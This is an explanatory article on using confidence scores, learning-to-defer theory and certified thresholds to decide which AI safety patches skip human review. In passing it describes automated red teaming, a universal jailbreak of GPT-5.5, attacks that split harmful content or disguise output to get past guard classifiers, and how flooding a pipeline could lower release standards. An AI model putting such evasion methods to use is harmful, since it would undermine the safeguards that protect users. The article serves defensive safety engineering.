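# Using Confidence Scores to Decide Which AI Safety Fixes Ship Without Human Review

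## AI safety patches, confidence scores and the choice between two routes

An AI safety patch is a change to an AI system, or to the filters around it, meant to stop a known kind of harmful behaviour. Developers learn of such behaviour largely through red teaming, which means attacking their own system to see where it fails. Much red teaming is now automated, with one AI model searching for inputs that make another misbehave. In some pipelines, a third model drafts the fix.

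These pipelines can produce fixes faster than people can read them. One option is to give every fix a confidence score, which estimates how likely it is to be right. Fixes that score above a threshold go straight into use, and the rest are handed to a person, which is called deferral. Coverage is the share of cases that the software settles alone. The arrangement works only if few bad fixes score above the threshold, since nobody checks those before release, and if reviewers judge the rest well.

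### One patch, from discovery to release

*A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) prints several rules from a self-improving filter system. In one case, after a language model answered the prompt "How to pick a lock", a second model wrote a rule that blocks any prompt in which "how to", "instructions" or "guide" comes at most 20 characters before "pick a lock".

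The prompt in this case came from a public list of harmful requests, but automated red teaming generates its own prompts. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with curated prompts in six categories of misbehaviour, had a model rewrite them repeatedly, and kept the versions that drew a worse response or were novel. The search found 47 confirmed failures in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, while human experts with the same query limit found 12.

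The next step is the judge, a model or set of detectors that decides whether a response is harmful. The detectors that Wei and colleagues built gave each prompt and response a score between 0 and 1 in every category, and they were right 89% of the time. A pipeline that writes a patch for every positive verdict will therefore sometimes patch behavior that was harmless.

Whoever writes the patch has to guess how far to generalise from one failure. The lock-picking rule looks for the exact words "pick a lock", which makes it both too narrow and too wide. It misses "How to pick the lock on a shed" but catches "How to stop burglars who pick a lock", which a worried homeowner might well type.

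The lock-picking rule went live after only a format check. RuleForge, an internal system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), puts its rules through more steps before deployment. It writes filter rules against attacks on websites, which is a different problem from AI misbehaviour, but the same steps apply. As Garg, Hager and colleagues (2026) explain in *RuleForge*, a model drafts five candidate rules for each vulnerability and gets up to five attempts to improve each one. The system then tests each candidate on ten invented web requests, seven malicious and three harmless, and passes it if it sorts at least eight correctly. Two errors are allowed because the model that invents the requests sometimes mislabels them, but this also means a rule can flag two of the three harmless requests and still pass.

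After the test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is given a separate prompt to estimate the probability that the rule misses some of the attacks and the probability that it detects something that merely accompanies the attack. Subtracting each from 1 gives a sensitivity score and a specificity score, and their product is the overall confidence, so a rule with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 gets 0.72. A rule needs at least 0.5 for sensitivity and 0.7 for specificity. If it falls short, it goes back to the writer model with the judge's reasons attached. Where it can, the pipeline also runs the surviving rules against recorded traffic, and security engineers then review every remaining rule. AWS limits how many vulnerabilities enter the pipeline to avoid overwhelming these engineers, a bottleneck that releasing rules by score would remove.

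*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), Uber's account of its own guard model, gives more detail about release. A guard model is a classifier that screens the inputs and outputs of a deployed AI system. Uber's works from lists of permitted and forbidden requests, and a patch is an edit to those lists. The edited version must clear preset thresholds on three sets of held-out examples, and a person must approve it however high it scores. It then runs in shadow mode, judging a sample of live traffic without affecting any user, before a staged rollout that starts with a limited part of the traffic. If performance drops, engineers stop the rollout and keep or restore the old version.

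### Kinds of patch

Adding a rule to a list and retraining a model are both safety patches, but they differ a good deal in how easily an operator can undo them and how much damage they can do.

| Kind of patch | What changes | How to undo it | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter rule | One pattern in a list | Switch off that rule | Harmless requests that fit the pattern |
| Guard-model update | The classifier that screens inputs or outputs | Put the old classifier back | Any request the classifier now misreads |
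| System-prompt change | The standing instructions a model reads before each conversation | Restore the old text | Refusals and helpfulness in every conversation |
| New checkpoint | The weights of the model itself | Return to the old weights, and lose everything else the new ones improved | Any behaviour of the model |

The system prompt is an odd case because changes to it are easy to reverse but affect every response. Many teams can change little else. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) notes that developers who use a model as a managed service often cannot alter its weights, so they put prompts and filters around it. Uber's figures illustrate the effect that editing instructions can have. When Pal and colleagues added a list of forbidden requests to a guard that already had a well-tuned list of permitted ones, the share of harmless requests it blocked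 rose from 3.6% to 8.2%.

Retraining a guard model need not disrupt users so much. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's updated guard refuses 0.05% of production traffic. But an operator cannot read a classifier's weights like a filter rule, and so must rely on tests to know what an update has done.

A new checkpoint (a new saved version of the model's weights) has no separate fix to remove. Slater points out that changing a defence trained into the weights takes more training. A threshold of 0.9 that is sensible for a filter rule may therefore be too risky for a checkpoint, even if the score is equally accurate for both.

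### What the confidence is about

Suppose the lock-picking rule had come with a score of 0.9. That number could refer to any of four claims:

- the failure is real;
- the patch stops the observed case;
- the patch stops related cases;
- the patch does no damage elsewhere.

Whether the failure is real depends on the policy as well as the model's output. Some operators would be happy for a model to explain lock-picking, so the rule fixes nothing for them. OpenAI found a similar mistake when it investigated GPT-5.5's poor result on an automatic safety evaluation. It traced the result to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, which its policies permit. A patch written in response could have scored perfectly on that evaluation while making the model worse at translation.

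The claim that a patch stops the observed case is the easiest to check, since testers can run the attack again, but this check does not always happen. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that got past its safeguards on every malicious hacking request in the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version.

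Related cases are harder because somebody has to think of them. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, a type of guard model, held up well against universal jailbreaks in testing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes, in general terms, two broad weaknesses that further attacks exposed. Attackers could split harmful material into innocent-looking pieces, or get the model to disguise its output.

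Damage that a fix causes elsewhere is easy to overlook for a similar reason. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined AI coding agents' fixes for slow software and found that nearly half of the 30 merged fixes changed how the program behaved on inputs their tests never reached.

Researchers who test AI-written security patches for ordinary software check such claims separately. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) counts a patch as a full success only if the program still builds, the original exploit causes no security-related crash in any of ten runs, the project's existing tests pass, and the test that the human developers wrote for their own fix passes too. A patch can pass the exploit check and fail any of the others.

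A score that covers only one of the four claims can overstate the chance that all four hold. If each held with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all four would hold only 66% of the time. The claims are not independent, because widening the lock-picking rule to catch "pick the lock" and "open a lock without a key" makes it better on related cases but worse on requests from locksmiths.

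Combining several claims into one number hides this trade-off. *Lattice* (2026), a system that updates its own guardrails, accepts an update only if the F1 score does not fall. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of violations caught. Uber's extra list of forbidden requests would have failed that test because it lowered F1 from 95.8% to 95.0%, but it also cut the share of bad requests that got through from 4.7% to 2.0%. A bank might want that edit and a travel agency might not, but the F1 test would reject it for both.

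### Calibration and discrimination

Even a score with a clear meaning can go wrong in its values or in its ordering. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency: of the fixes that score 0.9, about 90% should turn out right. The usual measure of the gap is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the items into groups with similar scores, takes the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the differences, weighted by group size:

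ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of items in group g and N the total. Zero is perfect.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' absolute values. The common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good fix scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

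Confidence scores can rank patches perfectly and still be badly calibrated. In an imaginary set of ten patches, five are good and score 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, and five are bad and score 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90. Every good patch scores higher than every bad one, so AUROC is 1. But average confidence is 0.945 and only half the patches are good, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.445 when all ten are in one group. A team that ships every patch scoring 0.9 or above would ship all five bad ones. If every patch scored 0.5 instead, ECE would be zero, but the scores wouldn't help the team choose between patches.

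Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Anyone with enough labelled examples can map the old scores to calibrated ones, or move the threshold to 0.95, but no remapping that preserves the order can fix a bad ranking. Some designs use only the ranking. *Abstain and Validate* (2025), on automatic bug repair, describes accepting patches above a chosen percentile of the current batch, which guards against scores that drift over time and suits a fixed number of reviewing hours. However, the patches in the top tenth of a bad batch may still be bad.

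On a test of 100 rules, RuleForge's score had an ECE of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.75, which means it ranked a good rule above a bad one about three times in four. That is useful for sorting a queue but rather weak as the only basis for release. Garg and colleagues also asked the model that wrote each rule how confident it was in it. The answers always fell between 0.7 and 0.9 and did not usefully separate good rules from bad. Asking a model to look for specific flaws worked better than asking whether the rule was correct.

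A score can also be misleadingly high when it rests on little evidence. A rule that has been tried once and was right has a perfect record. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), a guardrail that learns from user reports, therefore uses a cautious lower estimate instead of the raw success rate. After s successes and c failures, it models the rule's true accuracy with the distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) and takes a low percentile of it as the confidence. At the 5th percentile, one success out of one gives about 0.22, and 20 out of 20 gives about 0.87. The system applies separate thresholds to rules that refuse requests and rules that allow them, since wrongly refusing a request and wrongly allowing one do different harm.

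All such figures describe the cases on which they were measured. Distribution shift is a difference between those cases and the ones scored in use. Safety patches tend to cause it, because attackers who find one way blocked try another. Recalibrating on old data may then help less than expected, and recalibration can fall short even in a controlled test. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) studied a model that decides which cases to escalate in four simulated workflows, including releasing payments and containing security breaches. The model's confidence was miscalibrated as shipped. After recalibration, the system still missed its preset error target on both test tracks, and the decisions it accepted included security mistakes made with high confidence.

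### Errors on each route

The main risk of the automatic route is shipping a bad fix, which may leave the vulnerability open or block people who were doing nothing wrong. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) treats these failures unequally. It caps the share of attacks that get through, then tries to allow as many harmless requests as it can.

Raising the confidence threshold reduces bad releases, but the system also handles fewer cases. *ContractRL* (2026) measured this trade-off in a related task, the automatic repair of faulty calls that AI agents make to other software. At a threshold of 0.50, the system acted on 95% of cases, and 7.2% of its repairs were wrong. At 0.90, it acted on 40%, and 1.7% were wrong. For every 1,000 cases, the higher threshold reduces bad repairs from about 68 to 7 but increases the number of cases left over from about 52 to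 595. If people review the leftover cases, they have more than ten times as many to check.

The human route also goes wrong, most predictably through delay. While a good fix waits for review, anyone who finds the failure can still exploit it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that queues have grown now that AI writes much of the company's code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has been falling, and some large groups had thousands waiting. A well-prepared patch can shorten part of the review. According to *XLA from the Trenches* (2026), engineers on XLA, a compiler for machine-learning programs, found that a small patch with a minimal failing test let an expert confirm in seconds that the bug was real, though the expert still has to judge the fix.

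Reviewers may also reject a good fix. In five software repositories that *Merged, Not Measured* examined, maintainers merged 41% of the contributions from AI agents and 80% of those from people. Prejudice and worse code may each explain part of the gap, but the merge rates alone don't show how much.

Reviewers may also approve a bad fix, sometimes out of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automatic recommendation against one's own judgement or the evidence. Nine of the 30 merged fixes for slow software brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Most of the tests that came with the merged fixes also passed on the unfixed code, so reviewers could not have used them to tell whether the fix worked. Approving a bad fix may be the worst outcome for a safety patch, because the review delayed it without catching the problem and the fix now has a person's approval.

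### No test of the whole arrangement

No published study appears to have tested the full process on AI safety patches, with confidence scores deciding which patches skip human review, people reviewing the rest, and someone counting the errors in both groups. The evidence therefore comes from tests of individual parts, such as judges, scores, fixes and reviewers, and from other settings where similar systems already run.

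Meta's RADAR, which handles ordinary code changes, is the closest of these. It releases an AI-written change without human review if the change passes a set of fixed rules, a learned risk score puts it among the safer ones, and an AI reviewer finds no sign of risk and gives a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released more than 331,000. Adams and colleagues report that engineers reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and that production incidents were a fiftieth as common.

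Those numbers are impressive, but RADAR picks changes that already look safe, so they should cause less trouble whoever reviews them. Meta could have removed this problem by assigning changes to the two routes at random, but it did not. The study also measured reverts, incidents and waiting times, which do not show how many bad changes human reviewers caught among those RADAR sent them. Unlike AI safety patches, ordinary code changes do not face an adversary who looks for whatever the last patch missed.

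Outside companies like Meta, the automatic route is still rare. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026), which traced the work of AI coding agents through software repositories, found 54 merges that automation authorised, or 0.07%.

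## Theory: when it pays to hand the decision to a person

The right release threshold depends on how much damage a bad patch does and how much a human check costs. Researchers in pattern recognition faced the same question when deciding which inputs a classifier should pass to a slower procedure. Chow (1970) gave the standard answer in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. In the loss-based form that *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* traces to him, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and declining to answer has a loss of c. If the classifier's best guess is right with probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the classifier should answer when p is above 1 − c and decline otherwise. If c is 0.1, the threshold is 0.9.

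Chow's rule assigns the same loss to every rejected case, as if the person who takes it over never made a mistake. It also requires p to be the true probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of input.

### Counting the reviewer's mistakes

Learning to defer drops the first of these assumptions. The router, which picks who decides, takes account of the person's errors as well as the software's. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the expected loss of the whole system as

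L(h, r) = E[ ℓ(x, y, h(x)) · 1{r(x) = 0} + ℓ_exp(x, y, m) · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here x is the information about a case available to the software, y is the right answer, h(x) is the classifier's answer and m is the expert's. The router's output r(x) is 0 if the case goes to the classifier and 1 if it goes to the expert. The symbol 1{...} equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so each case adds either the classifier's loss ℓ or the expert's loss ℓ_exp.

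To minimise this loss, the router should choose the route with the lowest expected loss for each case. If every mistake adds a loss of 1 and consulting the expert adds none, it should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) adds a fixed penalty c for consulting the second decider. The router should then defer only if the second decider's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than c. The second decider in the paper is a larger model, but the same mathematics applies to a person.

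A confidence score that describes only the patch doesn't estimate how well a human reviewer would judge it. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that such a score is enough if the second decision-maker is equally accurate on every case. The score can fail badly when the reviewers are specialists. Suppose a team's reviewers are excellent at reading filter rules but can tell very little about a new checkpoint. A router that uses only the score will send them every checkpoint with a low score, even though they may judge these no better than the software did.

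### Training the router

A team with records of past patches, the reviewers' decisions and the eventual outcomes could train a router on them, aiming for the one that would have made the fewest mistakes. The number of mistakes is hard to minimise directly because it changes in jumps. A small change to the router's parameters usually alters no decision, so the training algorithm gets no information about which direction is better. Developers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss.

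A surrogate loss is consistent if minimising it over all possible functions leads to the same decisions as minimising the true loss. With an inconsistent surrogate, a team could collect more and more data and still make the wrong choices about which fixes to ship automatically and which to send to a person.

Mozannar and Sontag obtain a consistent surrogate by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. The model gives each answer a share s, and the shares add up to 1. For each training case, the loss is

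−log s_y − 1{m = y} · log s_defer

The first term gets smaller as the model gives a larger share to the right answer. The second rewards deferring, but only on cases the expert got right. At the minimum loss, each ordinary answer's share is proportional to the chance it is right, and the share for deferral to the chance the expert is right. Say a patch is good with probability 0.8 and reviewers judge such patches correctly 90% of the time. The shares are then 0.42 for "good", 0.11 for "bad" and 0.47 for "defer", so the patch goes to a reviewer.

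A simpler method trains one model to estimate the classifier's chance of being right and another to estimate the expert's, then compares the two estimates. This is consistent too, but Mozannar and Sontag describe how it can fail when the models are simple. In their toy example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, and no straight line classifies both groups correctly. A linear classifier trained by itself is fitted to both groups and probably does poorly on each. If it is trained together with the router, the router can send the larger group to the expert, and the classifier can be fitted to the smaller one.

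*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) points out that joint training makes the classifier worst on the cases it is most likely to hand over. If the reviewers are away or overwhelmed, the software has to decide those cases anyway. For safety patches, this seems a strong reason to keep the score and the router separate, since reviewers are most likely to be overwhelmed during a wave of attacks.

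Consistency also assumes a model that can represent any function, which no real model can. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, constructed a case where a linear classifier and a linear router could together make no mistakes, but every earlier method they tried failed to find a good pair. Their own surrogate has realizable consistency, which means that if some pair in the chosen family of models makes no mistakes, minimising the surrogate over that family finds such a pair. They also proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a linear pair that does even slightly better than random guessing, including when a perfect pair exists. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) report that researchers first found surrogates with both kinds of consistency in 2024, and only for a single expert. They extend the result to several experts.

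### Several reviewers, fees and advice

When there are several experts, each needs its own cost. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) suggests writing the cost of expert j as α_j · 1{expert j is wrong} + β_j, where α_j is the penalty for a mistake and β_j is a fixed fee. A senior security engineer with a high fee could then be worth consulting about a checkpoint but not about a filter rule.

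*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) also lets the system choose what information to buy for the expert. For each expert, the best policy finds the advice, if any, that gives the lowest total of expected loss and fees. It then picks the expert with the lowest total. Advice is worth buying for a given expert only if it reduces the expected loss by more than its fee.

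Even this simple rule is easy to get wrong in training. Montreuil and colleagues analysed a natural surrogate that multiplies a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the advice. In their example, the first expert has a penalty of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while the second has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. But one version of the surrogate effectively rates each expert at twice the square root of the product of the two penalties, which gives 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second. It therefore selects the second expert, because the first expert's rating includes the 0.90 penalty for an option that nobody would use.

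### A worked threshold

With a single reviewer and a known probability, the calculation needs no training. Take a patch that is good with probability p. Releasing a bad patch costs 100, review costs 2, the delay costs 1, and reviewers miss 30% of bad patches. To keep things simple, suppose they never reject a good one. The expected costs are

shipping: 100(1 − p)

review: 2 + 1 + 0.3 × 100(1 − p) = 3 + 30(1 − p)

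Shipping is cheaper when 70(1 − p) is less than 3, which means when p exceeds about 0.957. In general,

threshold = 1 − (review cost + delay cost) / (damage × (1 − miss rate))

A perfect reviewer would raise the threshold to 0.97, so weaker review justifies more automation. Weaker review still takes 3 units but catches fewer bad patches, while automatic shipping is no safer than before. At p = 0.96, the expected loss is 4 units from shipping, 3 from perfect review and 4.2 from the weaker review. Shipping is the better choice here only because review is poor. If reviewers missed 97% of bad patches, the threshold would drop to zero and the team would ship everything. A team whose threshold is low for this reason should probably improve its reviewing before it automates.

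One way to do that is to buy advice. Suppose a report on how the patch handles recorded traffic costs 1 and cuts the miss rate from 30% to 10%. At p = 0.90, review costs 5 with the report and 6 without it, while shipping without review costs 10. Above p = 0.95, the report costs more than it saves.

Wrong rejections also lower the threshold. If reviewers rejected 10% of good patches, and each wrong rejection caused a loss of 20 because the vulnerability stayed open, the threshold would be about 0.93.

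### When 0.97 really means 0.85

Suppose a patch scores 0.97, but only 85% of patches with that score are good. The team calculates an expected loss of 3 from shipping and 3.9 from review, so it ships the patch. At the true rate of 85%, the expected loss is 15 from shipping and 7.5 from review. The team's formula is correct, but because the score is miscalibrated, the team chooses the option with twice the expected loss.

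Smaller errors do much less harm. If the true figure were 0.95, the expected loss would be 5 from shipping and 4.5 from review. Choosing the wrong route adds only the difference between the two losses, which is small near the threshold. But a team can't easily tell whether its error is small or large. Even with 100 labelled patches that have the same score, 96 of them good, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, which covers both 0.93 and 0.99.

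Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, measured the losses from misplaced trust in a confidence score. They had language models answer each question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as the score. On medical exam questions, even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger of two models was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. They compared routers by regret, the extra loss relative to a policy that knows the true accuracy at every score. A router that treated each score as the probability of a right answer had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best router that learned from experts' corrections. On two sets of mathematics problems, where the scores were more informative, treating them as probabilities worked fairly well.

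### Why one threshold cannot serve every patch

The threshold of 0.957 is for one set of costs. The table below applies the same formula to other patches, keeping the miss rate at 30%. The costs are invented, but they are higher for the checkpoint because it is harder to undo and takes longer to review.

| Patch | Damage if bad | Review cost | Delay cost | Ship when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
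| Original example | 100 | 2 | 1 | 0.957 |
| Filter rule | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.571 |
| Filter rule during an attack | 10 | 2 | 4 | 0.143 |
| New checkpoint | 10,000 | 20 | 10 | 0.996 |
| New checkpoint during an attack | 10,000 | 20 | 100 | 0.983 |

If the team used 0.957 as the threshold for all of these, it would send a filter rule with p = 0.90 to review at a cost of 3.3, when shipping it would have an expected cost of 1. It would also ship a checkpoint with p = 0.96 at an expected cost of 400, when review would cost 150.

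During an attack, delay does ten times as much harm. This hardly changes the answer for the checkpoint but changes it completely for the filter rule. A rule that is more likely bad than good can be worth shipping if it might stop an attack and somebody can remove it later. This depends on the operator noticing that the rule is bad. If a filter blocks harmless requests unnoticed for six months, the damage is more than 10.

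### Costs that nobody knows

Teams rarely know how much damage a bad patch will do. If the damage in the original example were 300, the threshold would be 0.986, and if it were 30, the threshold would be 0.857. Teams can still use the formula in reverse, to find the damage that a chosen threshold implies. A team that picks 0.9 because it is a round number, with the same review cost and miss rate, is acting as if a bad patch does about 43 in damage, or 14 times the cost of reviewing one. That may be about right for a system prompt that an operator can restore quickly, but it is hard to defend for a checkpoint.

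### Patches that fail together

The calculation also treats each patch separately. Shipping ten patches with p = 0.96 has an expected loss of 40, whether or not their failures are related. But if all ten depend on the same verdict by a judge, there is a 4% chance that the verdict is wrong and all ten are bad, for a loss of 1,000. If failures are independent, the chance of that is practically zero. An operator that could cope with one bad release but not ten should therefore set a higher threshold, or at least avoid shipping related patches on the same day.

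### A reviewer whose accuracy changes

The 30% miss rate is an average, but the rule should use the miss rate for patches with the score in question. The judge has already misjudged any bad patch with a high score, and reviewers may misjudge it for the same reasons. If reviewers missed 80% of such patches, the threshold would fall to 0.85. A team that tested its reviewers on obviously bad patches would overestimate how much review helps near the threshold.

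A person's accuracy can also depend on how many cases the router sends them. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) model a person who improves during a short warm-up and then tires, with only deferred cases adding to the fatigue. In one of their example curves, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. Their router tracks the person's workload and defers the cases where the person helps most. On four image-classification tasks, and at every level of coverage, it beat routers that assume constant human accuracy. However, the tests simulated people using the same kind of curve, so the results show how much such a router gains if its model of fatigue is right.

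In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) use a router that relies on the expert's recent record, without assuming a particular curve for how the expert's accuracy changes over time. The optimal rule compares the classifier's accuracy with the expert's accuracy at that moment. They cite a mammography exercise in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. For patches, the equivalent would be reviewers wrongly rejecting more of them as the day goes on.

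Under these models, a team would ship more patches without review when its reviewers are tired. In the original example, a rise in the miss rate from 30% to 50% lowers the threshold from 0.957 to 0.94. Waiting would often be better, but a router that can only ship now or review now can't choose it. For a patch with p = 0.90, shipping costs 10 and review by a tired person costs 8. If waiting until morning adds 1 to the delay cost and brings the miss rate back to 30%, the total is 7.

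More elaborate theory still has this weakness. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) states that its analysis assumes a fixed mix of cases in deployment, and that changes in the experts' behaviour or availability would need a further model. In safety work, both the mix of cases and the reviewers' availability are likely to change, since attackers adapt and reviewers get busy.

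### When reviewers run out of time

The simplest way to account for limited reviewer time is to cap the share of cases that the router may defer, as Mozannar and colleagues do. The team must then choose which cases to review, and the least confident ones are not always the best choice. Using the figures in the table, reviewing a filter rule with p = 0.50 saves only 0.5, while reviewing a checkpoint with p = 0.98 saves 110. Although the checkpoint takes ten times as much effort to review, it is still by far the better use of reviewer time.

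Alves and colleagues automate this kind of choice for fraud detection. One model estimates how likely the software is to be right about a case, and another does the same for each analyst. An optimiser then assigns a batch of cases to minimise the expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's capacity. In tests with nine simulated analysts, this cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. The method needs only one analyst's decision per past case, which matters because few teams have every reviewer judge every case.

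A fixed cap doesn't help much when the workload changes from hour to hour. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study social media platforms such as Facebook, which reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. They argue that fixed thresholds waste reviewers' time in quiet periods and create long queues in busy ones. Their algorithm sends a post to a person only if the expected loss from leaving it to the software exceeds the delay that reviewing it would add for other posts. It estimates that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting.

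Saketos and colleagues derive the best threshold for a model with a queue and experts who never make mistakes. The router again compares the expected cost of a wrong automatic answer with the full cost of deferring, including the extra waiting that one more case causes. The threshold falls as the queue grows, and when the queue is full the software has to accept every automatic answer. In the original patch example, if ten patches were already waiting and each added 1 to the delay cost, the threshold would fall from 0.957 to 0.814. Anyone who could flood the pipeline with failures that need fixing could therefore lower the standard for automatic release.

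Reviewers may lower their own standards in the same way. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model people who check drafts written by AI and decide which ones deserve attention. A draft is worth checking if its risk of error exceeds

π* = θ / (κK)

where θ is the cost of a unit of reviewer time, κ is how quickly checking reduces the risk, and K is the loss from an error that gets through. Time costs more when the queue is long, so θ rises with congestion. In their numerical example, an increase in risky drafts raises the threshold from a risk of 0.11 to 0.33. A draft with a 30% risk of error would get a check in the calmer period and none in the riskier one. No one in this model is lazy or biased. Skipping the check is the rational response to the queue.

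Shipping more patches without review doesn't always save time, because bad releases create repair work. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, errors that escape review come back to the same team as repairs. Suppose reviewing a patch takes one hour, cleaning up after a bad one takes 20, and reviewers catch 70% of bad patches. For 100 patches with p = 0.90, shipping them all without review leads to 200 hours of repairs. Reviewing them all takes 100 hours and leaves 60 hours of repairs, for a total of 160. With these figures, skipping review saves time only when p is above about 0.93.

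Shipping without review also deprives the team of information about its scores. In the model that Saketos and colleagues use, only an expert review shows whether an answer was right. If a few early cases make a score look more reliable than it is, the router stops deferring cases with that score, so no further reviews can expose the mistake. Their algorithm therefore uses a cautious estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have come in. Lykouris and Weng reserve a place in the queue for cases that are reviewed mainly to obtain a label. Complaints or a new attack may eventually expose a bad safety patch, but one that leaves a vulnerability open can go unnoticed for a long time. To learn how often its high scores are wrong, a team has to keep sending some high-scoring patches to people, even when the formula favors shipping them without review.

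## Theory: thresholds with statistical guarantees, and what breaks them

A team can set a threshold by treating confidence scores as a ranking, even if a score of 0.97 doesn't mean a 97% chance of being right. It can check how often past patches above each possible threshold turned out bad, and pick the threshold from those results. If it also leaves a margin for chance variation in those results, it can state a limit on the failure rate and say how sure it is that the limit holds.

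*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) works out thresholds with statistical guarantees for AI judges. The judge reads two texts, predicts which one most people would prefer, and attaches a confidence score. It gives a verdict only when the score is above a threshold. The paper calls this selective evaluation.

### Choosing the threshold step by step

Suppose a team wants at most 10% of its released patches to be bad, and wants to be 90% sure of this. It starts with scored past patches that people have audited, so it knows which were bad. For each candidate threshold, the team counts the patches that score above it (n) and how many of those are bad (k).

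The observed failure rate k/n may be low by luck, so the team calculates an upper bound, which is the largest failure rate R that satisfies

P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

Bin(n, R) is the number of failures in n patches if each fails with probability R, and δ is the accepted risk of error, here 0.1. If the true rate were any higher than the bound, a result this good would turn up less than 10% of the time. Some invented figures:

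| Threshold | Patches above it | Bad patches | Observed failure rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 9.4% |
| 0.95 | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 16 | 8.0% | 11.0% |

The team starts with the strictest threshold and lowers it as long as the bound stays below 10%. Here it stops at 0.95 because 0.90 fails the test, even though only 8% of the patches at that threshold were bad.

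The team tests thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, so it can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one on its list passes. The chance of that is at most 10%. If the team instead tried hundreds of thresholds and kept any that passed, some bad ones would pass by luck.

The limit applies to the average patch above the threshold. In the table, 4 of the 60 patches that scored between 0.95 and 0.99 were bad, so about 93% were good. That is acceptable under a 10% limit on the whole group, but it falls below the cost-based threshold of 0.957 from the original patch example, so a team using that threshold would have sent those 60 to review.

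### How well it worked

Jung and colleagues tested the method on pairs of summaries that people had already compared. They set a target of 90% agreement with the human majority, used 500 labelled examples to choose thresholds, and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. Their system was a cascade in which a small, cheap model judged each pair first and passed it to a larger one if its confidence was below the threshold. GPT-4 was the last model in the cascade.

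| Method | Share of cases decided | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 decides when its raw confidence is at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold chosen from the observed failure rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Certified cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Using labelled examples was not enough by itself, because the lowest threshold that meets the target on the sample has roughly an even chance of missing it on new cases. The certified cascade decided almost as many cases and met the target about twice as often. This suggests that most of the improvement came from allowing for sampling error, although the two systems also used different judges.

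The certificate still failed in about one run in eleven, as δ = 0.1 allows. A team has only one set of labelled examples, so it can't tell whether its own certificate is one of the failures. The cascade also left 44% of cases undecided. On a second dataset, of chatbot answers, Jung and colleagues found that people agreed with each other less about the undecided cases (82%) than about the decided ones (90%). If the same is true of patches, the deferred ones will be harder than average for reviewers too.

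### The price of a strict limit

A failure rate of 10% is too high for most safety patches, and lower limits require many more audited patches. If 1% of patches are bad, the chance of finding none in an audit of n patches is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. A team that wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% therefore needs about 299 audited patches with no failures. A 5% limit requires 59 patches, and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995.

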